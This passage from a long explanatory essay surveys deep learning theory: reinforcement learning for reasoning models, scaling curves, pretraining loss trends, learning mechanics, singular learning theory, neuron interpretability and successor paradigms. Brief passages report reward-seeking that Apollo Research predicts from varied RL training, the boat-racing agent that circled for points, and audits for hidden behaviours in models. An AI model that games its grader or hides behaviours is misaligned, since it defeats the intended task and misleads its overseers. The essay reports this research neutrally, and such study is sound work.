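The derivation is clean, but like the universal approximation theorem, it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length. For 1,000 swaps, a transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, in only about ten rounds. The theorem gives a reason why written steps could help, but it doesn't predict how much they help on a real exam question.

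### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University started the main dispute about reasoning models in April 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

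The trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them when each had hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable at what they could already do, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

A made-up test of two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Afterwards, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model cannot score above 50%.

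Several groups replied. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer training did widen the range. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts right answers that come from bad reasoning. This matters when a model gets so many attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American math contest that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

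In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same experiments. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family on 48,000 math problems. Usually, training raised success on one attempt but lowered success within 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training on math raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the effect on the range of programming-contest problems Qwen could solve.

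They also sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the view that training narrows the range of strategies a model uses. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not be new to the model, since one that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

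Their theory treats answering a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training removes the strategies with less support from the training problems and leaves the others in their old proportions. Suppose a model picks algebra 50% of the time, trial and error 30% and a diagram 20%, and that only the last two work on the training problems. After training, it picks them 60% and 40% of the time. On a related new problem, its chance of picking the right strategy doubles if the problem needs a diagram but falls to zero if it needs algebra.

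This explains how one mechanism can widen the range of solvable problems in some cases and narrow it in others. Pass@1,024 depends mainly on problems that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts, because a modest change can bring them within reach or put them out of reach. But the theory can't settle whether reinforcement learning creates strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of them.

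*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a different answer, based on models that have to abandon a habit after it fails. When too few groups of attempts contained a success, training only strengthened the old habit. Above a threshold, the models learned to switch and applied this to other rules. Whether reinforcement learning "only sharpens" would then depend on the number of successes, so a larger budget could change the answer. The evidence comes from small artificial worlds. The one real pretrained model in the study, OLMo-3-7B, couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the test.

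### Curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues looked for a counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of computing power, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, M is the amount of computing that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, M = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the model solves 40% of the problems after 2,000 hours, 52% after 8,000 and 58% after 32,000. This curve has a true plateau at 60%, whereas people can dispute whether a power law with an unknown floor has one.

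The fits predict well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the second half followed it closely. However, the ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe. Computing the last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. No theory would have predicted that rounding error was lowering the ceiling by nine percentage points, and a team that hadn't found the error could have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of the method.

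A year later, Cheng and colleagues derived the S-shaped curve from their model of strategies, along with a simpler rule in which each doubling of computing power adds the same amount. The derivation covers only a limited stretch of training and assumes that the model being trained has stopped improving at carrying out its strategies. Over such a stretch the two formulas are almost indistinguishable, although only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling. When they extended two runs to nearly twice the computing power, the run on math alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run on math and code bent towards a ceiling.

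Other work asks which behaviours spread during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of the attempts and has an average advantage Ā, each batch of training raises its log-weight, which determines how likely the behaviour is, by

κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Take a behaviour whose rewards are one standard deviation above those of the alternatives. Its advantage over the group average is then 1 − π. At a share of 50% the product π × Ā is 0.25, and at 1% it is about 0.01, so the common behaviour gains 25 times as much per batch. A useful but rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it crowds out the rest. Using both the starting share and the advantage gave more accurate predictions than the starting share alone.

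Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model, where reward-seeking can prevail even if it starts out very rare, given enough variety. Dwarkesh describes the companies' current bet as training on millions of tasks in thousands of different environments, so people will be able to check this prediction.

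These results include good descriptions and some successful predictions, but derivations only for simplified models. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that keeping only the strongest direction of change in the weight matrices recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Theory has yet to explain this regularity, and they describe the way parameters change during reinforcement learning as poorly understood.

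### Where progress stands in December 2026

For two years, outsiders had to guess whether pretraining had stalled. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on held-out code from its own software, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also compared loss with an index of general capability, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

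| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their capability scores differed by up to 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

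The reports of November 2024 were therefore partly right. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4, from early 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But this plateau over time doesn't show that extra computing power had stopped lowering the loss. GPT-4o was much cheaper to use than GPT-4, so OpenAI probably wasn't aiming for the lowest possible loss. When it did train a much larger model, GPT-4.5, the loss fell. Reviewers had good reason to call that model poor value, since o1 and o3 scored higher without any such improvement in pretraining.

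Progress in pretraining has since sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 40% to 47% between the two models. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining never hit a limit.

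The data have weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in the years when the curve was flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also hasn't published how much computing power it used to train each model, so a chart of loss against time can't show whether the models still follow a scaling law. Even so, a plateau in prediction error is hard to reconcile with a loss that is falling faster than before. A plateau may appear later for a harmless reason, because the loss has to flatten as models approach the unknown minimum set by the text itself.

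Scores on finished work have risen even more. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most projects still fall below a professional standard, but the top score rose sixteenfold in 13 months.

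Progress on broader indices also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. That was five months before o1, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, but they seem to be a large part of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models best described all three, with a one-time jump followed by progress two to three times as fast.

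Overall capability has thus not plateaued. The episode also counts against step 2 of the argument, because when gains from one input seemed to stall, companies added a training stage to the networks they already had. A reasoning model is still a pretrained transformer trained by gradient descent, so results about width and learning rates still apply. Marcus has argued that systems that use symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, vindicate his hybrid view. He is partly right, because the checker in reinforcement learning is often an ordinary rule-based program. But the part that learns is the same kind of network that he thought had plateaued.

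Step 3 fared better, although it did not require a new paradigm. Khatri and colleagues published their fitted curve about a year after o1 came out, and Cheng and colleagues derived its shape for a simplified model about a year later. Nobody can yet calculate the ceiling of such a curve before training starts.

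## The 2026 dispute over whether a theory is coming

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that the scattered results on wide networks, learning rates and loss curves are the beginnings of a single science. They named it learning mechanics because the gradient moves a network's parameters during training, much as forces move objects. They were arguing for their own field. The group includes Arthur Jacot, who helped discover the neural tangent kernel, and Jeremy Cohen, who helped discover the edge of stability.

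### The case for learning mechanics

They offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- The mathematics gets simpler when width or depth goes to infinity, and the results still shed light on finite networks. The split between lazy and rich training is an example.
- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. Besides scaling laws, there is a geometric pattern in image classifiers. When a network learns to sort images into four classes, its last hidden layer ends up placing the classes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.
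- Theorists understand how some training settings trade off. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and takes half as many steps, ordinary gradient descent follows nearly the same path.
- Different systems often end up alike. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Researchers have also reported that the internal representations of language and vision models become more similar as the models improve. This last line of evidence is less secure than it looks because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

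Deep linear networks show what a solved case looks like. These are networks without the nonlinear function in each unit, so they can only compute linear functions. Their layers still multiply one another, however, which makes training nonlinear. With two layers of one unit each, the output is w₁w₂x. Suppose that the right answer is sx, the inputs have a typical size of 1, and both weights start out small and equal. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the product u = w₁w₂ at the rate

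du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. Suppose a larger network has to learn two independent patterns of this kind, with strengths of 4 and 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. At time 1.0, the network has learned half of the strong pattern but less than 1% of the weak one. It doesn't learn half of the weak one until time 3.5. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep linear networks learn their patterns one after another, strongest first, given suitable inputs and starting weights. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the toy model captures part of how they learn.

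Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the training procedure and makes numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should cover training, internal representations and final weights together, and it should be simple, useful and explicit about where it breaks down. They hope it will lead to much less tuning, tools for designing data sets and firmer foundations for safety work.

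They also list ten open questions that they expect a theory to answer within the next decade. Several are broad, such as what structure natural data has, how to define the features a network learns, and whether training minimizes some precise measure of complexity. Others are closer to engineering. For example, nobody can fully explain why the optimizer Adam works better than plain gradient descent for large language models.

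### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that competent people have been trying for decades and still have no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that experiments are now cheap and fast, and that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the field. Major sciences have also usually taken several decades to develop. This is a good reason not to read too much into past failures, but it doesn't address Nguyen's worry that AI researchers keep producing new objects to explain, because each new generation of models gives theorists both more to study and more to catch up with.

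Other critics think that the networks theorists understand are far too primitive to help with a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts are already useful. They mention scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, theoretically motivated optimizers, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to estimate which training examples influenced an output. Scaling laws are a weak example compared with the others, because they are useful without any derivation.

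Some people object that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe the high-level behavior that matters, such as whether a model deceives its users. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behavior to psychology, and think all three are necessary. But psychologists rarely need physics, so the analogy also suggests that learning mechanics could succeed and still contribute little to predicting what a model will do.

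They largely accept the objection that the field needs a theory of data, but reply that it also needs a theory of how networks learn from the data.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They reply that theory is useful in the meantime, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. The second reply looks weaker after the mathematical results that AI systems produced later in 2026. Still, much of the difficulty in deep learning theory is deciding what to prove, which an open conjecture already specifies. The third reply holds even if AI systems develop the theory entirely on their own.

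### A reviewer's partial change of mind

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* came a few days after the same writer published a critical LessWrong review of the paper by Simon and colleagues. The reviewer thought that Simon and colleagues had argued more convincingly that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, most of the research explained phenomena that were already known. The main exception was hyperparameter scaling, but people can also derive those rules from experiments or toy models. The reviewer added that learning mechanics doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model.

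The reviewer then partly recanted after rereading some older papers. The reviewer had remembered μP as the achievement of one genius, Greg Yang, but found that Yang had built on the earlier work at Google Brain. One person's brilliant result is weaker evidence that more will follow than a tradition in which people build on each other's work and experiments confirm their predictions. The reviewer now recommends this work to mathematically minded newcomers, but still considers a full theory far from established.

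One commenter argued instead that the missing explanation is probably in the data, because the existing theory of networks and training is fairly impressive and still has so much trouble explaining the best language models. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the tasks' loss functions alone.

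The reviewer answered that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization can't ignore what the network is learning. The reviewer added that the learner must matter too, since a rock doesn't generalize however much data it gets. Experiments on small models support both points, because changing either the training tasks or the type of attention made a large difference.

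### Singular learning theory

A different route to a theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can give exactly the same function. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out the consequences in singular learning theory, which he set out in a 2009 book. Some interpretability researchers have since used it to study how networks develop during training.

Suppose a model computes w₁w₂x and the right answer is always zero. The model is perfect if either weight is zero. If both weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, their product is within 0.01 of zero 5.6% of the time. In an ordinary model with two weights, only one pair of values is right, and a random pair lands within 0.01 of it 0.008% of the time. Good solutions therefore take up about 700 times as much room in the first model.

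The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this room shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In the example, λ is 1 for the ordinary model and 1/2 for the product. One can therefore think of 2λ as an effective number of parameters, the second item on Breiman's 1995 list of open questions.

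The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which keeps every possible setting of the weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. With n examples, the region of solutions with the most probability is approximately the one with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest average loss in that region. Suppose that one region has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while another has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 100. The simpler region has more probability up to about 104,000 examples. After that the more accurate region takes over, and the change is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on these totals. Researchers who use the theory hope to explain sudden changes during training in a similar way.

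But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path and doesn't compare regions. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why training this way works. Even a defender of the theory said no. The defender claimed that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly, and that knowing this earlier might have saved theorists years of confusion. The defender also expects the Bayesian probabilities to govern much of what gradient descent does, but said that this work is still to come. Another commenter noted that the theory shows networks favor some solutions but doesn't really show why those solutions are good.

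Another critic doubted that the formula describes overparameterized networks even under Bayesian learning. The formula is an approximation for large n that drops terms growing more slowly than ln n. At 10,000 examples ln n is only 9.2, so the dropped terms could easily be larger than the term with λ. The defender replied that scientists use such approximations successfully all the time, and that only experiments can show when they are valid. The critic thought that estimating the dropped terms could also show this.

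### Reading single neurons

Mechanistic interpretability has so far helped theory mainly by finding things to explain. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists began studying induction heads and the circuits for clock-like arithmetic after interpretability researchers had found them in trained models. Simon and colleagues hope to help interpretability in return by testing assumptions its researchers rely on, for example that only a few features matter for any one input.

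For years, researchers thought that individual neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers, were too confusing to study directly. A standard example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network without enough neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity into cleaner features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description of the network as the autoencoder's features did, so the second network may be unnecessary.

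Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped establish the older view, rejected much of it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. He also thinks InceptionV1's later layers were hard to interpret because of the model's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements that kept the model size and training data the same. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that another 7% or so have two related functions and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

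It is hard to tell how much of this is a discovery about networks and how much comes from better tools and a more generous standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the same network, so the difference comes from the people and tools examining it. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90% for Qwen.

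Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. In one of Cammarata's own examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one meaning with offshoots, but a stricter definition could count two.

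A description that merely sounds right is weak evidence, because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two things. Cammarata and his colleagues therefore also tested whether descriptions predict when a neuron fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

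Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They describe a neuron that is active for two inputs with little in common, a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent related concepts.

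These findings don't refute the account of scaling laws in which features share directions and interfere, because that account is about the vectors that carry information between layers, not the neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all add to vectors of only 1,600 numbers. Their contributions have to overlap, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

A list of neurons is also not a theory of how they work together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear account of what computation in a network is, and therefore of where one circuit ends and another begins. The InceptionV1 comparison also suggests that a network's readability depends on its design, so a successor to today's networks could be easier or harder to read.

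### What would count as evidence

Of the ten questions that Simon and colleagues list, the one about scaling laws has the clearest test, because they say that a theory must predict the exponents from first principles. Their working assumption is that a finite network approximates an infinite one, and they say that showing that finite size brings some general benefit developers can't get any other way would refute it. Most of the other questions have no such standard, so theorists in 2036 could reasonably disagree about whether anyone had explained what makes a good optimizer.

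The LessWrong reviewer instead asks for new insights that people who build models can use. Correct exponents might not qualify, since developers can already measure them. The theory of data that the commenter prefers would need to make claims specific enough to be wrong, and the commenter admitted that current ones mostly aren't. A method that correctly predicted which two of three tasks would help each other in training would be a good start.

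The critic of singular learning theory proposed testing whether networks under Bayesian learning generalize well even with so few examples that the terms the theory's formula drops are still larger than the ones it keeps. If they do, the theory can't be the explanation for their generalization. The critic expects this result for strongly overparameterized networks and invited the defender to predict the opposite.

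The practical test for interpretability is whether reading neurons works better than existing tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training.

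Nanda's standard is higher, because a safety argument has to rule out what the auditor hasn't found. He worries that a neuron for pointed objects, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Cammarata answers that understanding each neuron narrows down what the others could mean, so interpretations should become more reliable as more neurons are understood. He suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

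## Proposed successors to language models and the theory they already have

Step 3 of the argument is that a new paradigm starts with little theory. We can check this against the proposals of companies that want to go beyond language models, some of which raised more than a billion dollars each in 2026. Some of what researchers know about today's networks would still apply to each proposal. Most proposals also have some theory of their own, although much of it covers only small or idealized systems.

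### World models that predict representations

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. He argues that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA has an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The JEPA learns to predict one input's embedding from another's, for example the next video frame's from the current one's. The embeddings can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, whereas a model that generates video has to predict every pixel of the next frame.

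If the prediction also depends on an action, the system is a world model that a robot can use to plan. *LeWorldModel*, for example, tries out sequences of actions in embedding space, chooses one that should end near the goal, carries out the first part of it and then plans again, according to its 2026 paper.

A JEPA can make perfect predictions by giving every input the same embedding, but those embeddings are useless. Developers used to prevent this collapse with tricks. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, instead looked for the best distribution of embeddings when their future use is unknown. They concluded that it is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction.

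A linear model trained on the embeddings shows why equal widths help. The variance of its estimated weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over all directions, where λ is the variance of the embeddings in that direction. If two directions each have a variance of 1, the sum is 2. If their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance of the embeddings is the same but the sum is 10.5, so the variance of the estimated weights is about five times as large. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for some nonlinear methods, the Gaussian shape is also the best.

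They then built the training objective from this theorem. LeJEPA adds to the prediction error a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the embeddings onto random directions and measures how far each projection's distribution is from a bell curve. After a large network was trained this way on unlabeled ImageNet photographs, a simple linear classifier using its embeddings got 79% of test images right. Theory guided this design from the start, whereas theorists spent years trying to explain AlexNet after it worked.

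In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) went further. They imagine a world with hidden variables, such as positions and speeds, that a camera scrambles into images. If the variables are independent and Gaussian, and each keeps a correlation of ρ from one view to the next, the best possible LeJEPA encoder recovers them exactly, up to a rotation. It does so because any nonlinear distortion makes the two views harder to match. A linear function of a variable keeps the correlation ρ between views, while a purely quadratic one keeps only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³ (0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9).

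They also proved that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. Many real variables aren't Gaussian, such as the angle of a robot's joint, which wraps around. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the question to such cases, and *DSReg* (2026) tries to recover the individual variables instead of a rotated mixture of them.

The theorems assume that training reaches its target, or nearly so. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that it often doesn't. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings that used only 48 of 64 dimensions and optimized them to pass SIGReg's test, and all of them passed. In such a collapsed batch, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by about 0.10, which is close to the difference of about 0.09 that chance alone causes in a batch of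 256. Testing more directions doesn't help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 does, because it halves the differences due to chance.

Das and Chaudhari also think a Gaussian is the wrong target. In a true Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, but predictions are better when ambiguous images have shorter embeddings. On a dataset with 100 image classes, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. A penalty that enforced the Gaussian more strictly reached 80.0%, and dropping the independence condition raised this to 81.0%. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem is about minimizing the worst-case error over all possible tasks, and like the worst-case bounds of the 1990s, it can be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

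Planning is even less well understood. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) presents what it calls the first bound linking planning performance to pretraining error. But the link seems weak in practice. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), models that learned to push a T-shaped block into place kept getting better at prediction throughout training, but their success at planning stopped improving after the first pass through the data. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that mild visual changes sharply reduced most models' success.

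AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had no product by June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September one of its vice-presidents, Michael Rabbat, still described the company as being in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch report.

Other world models are closer to existing systems. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which generates images, video and 3D scenes, is a transformer, and the company reports that it improves with more computing power. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video, according to the news agency WAM.

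All these systems are deep networks, so results about width and gradient descent should carry over, with adjustments for new terms in the loss. Scaling laws for text would need new measurements. The simple form of step 3 is wrong about JEPAs, because they had a theory of their own before anyone knew whether they would succeed. Like language models, they lack a derivation of what gradient descent will learn from real data.

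### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, left to run Ineffable Intelligence in London, where he wants to build systems that learn by trial and error without imitating human data. The precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat the program Stockfish. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues by September. It had no product when Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* surveyed the field.

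The theory of such learning is older than the deep learning boom. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the total future reward. After each action it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the step size, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate of the total is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.5.

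Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the right values if the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof works because an exact update of the whole table would multiply the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 such updates would reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its original size.

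No computer could store the table for a game like Go, whose board has about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements of stones. A neural network can estimate the values instead, but then changing one estimate also changes others, and the proof no longer applies. For instance, suppose a model estimates the values of two situations as w and 2w, and there are never any rewards, so the right value of w is 0. If the agent learns only from moves from the first situation to the second, the update is

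w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w)

With the same α and γ as before, w grows by 8% per update. If it starts at 1, it is about 2,200 after 100 updates.

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that a related method converges for linear models, provided the agent follows a fixed strategy and learns from each situation as often as that strategy leads to it. They also constructed a nonlinear model for which the method diverges. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the proof doesn't cover them, though they often learn well anyway and developers have tricks to keep them stable.

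One result from the period does not require a table. In 1992, Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 paper on backpropagation, published a formula for the direction in which to change a network's weights to raise its average reward. The formula holds for any network whose action probabilities change smoothly with its weights, and developers train reasoning models with methods derived from it. However, it gives only the direction of the next step, and repeated steps may never reach the best behavior.

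Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a plan that would widen the gap. With Khurram Javed, a former student, he founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they think the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. Watkins and Dayan's proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, which would eventually stop such an agent from adapting.

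Even a perfect convergence proof would guarantee only a high reward, not the intended behavior. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. Silver's approach therefore has an established theory of small systems but little theory that predicts what a large one would learn. The part of existing theory that depends on the statistics of human text would also no longer apply.

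### Neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or structured concepts. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, runs Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March. Cao argues that a language model can't have truly new ideas by itself because its weights are fixed after training, whereas people keep revising a graph of concepts.

The evidence so far is thin. The company says an engineer asked its system for a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet, and it suggested a scaly lattice like a butterfly's wing. Scientists had already been publishing similar lattices for decades. Transformer's reporter and editor later gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got designs that looked passable to them.

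The symbolic half has the strongest theory of any candidate. In 1965 Alan Robinson published a reasoning method for first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects. If a conclusion follows from the premises, the method can eventually prove it, and it never proves one that doesn't follow. Logicians had shown in 1936 that no method can always recognize when a conclusion doesn't follow, so a search may run forever.

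These guarantees depend on premises that a network supplies, and a single misread fact can make the conclusion false. The combination is also hard to train because a rule either applies or it doesn't, like the threshold in a perceptron. Developers can replace strict rules with smooth approximations, but then the exact guarantees no longer hold during training. The theory of logic applies to systems of any size, but only to the part that doesn't learn.

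### A brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a successor that nobody has invented yet, with a learning algorithm like the human cortex's. He thinks the whole cortex runs one fairly simple algorithm, which starts from random connections, and that language models lack an equivalent.

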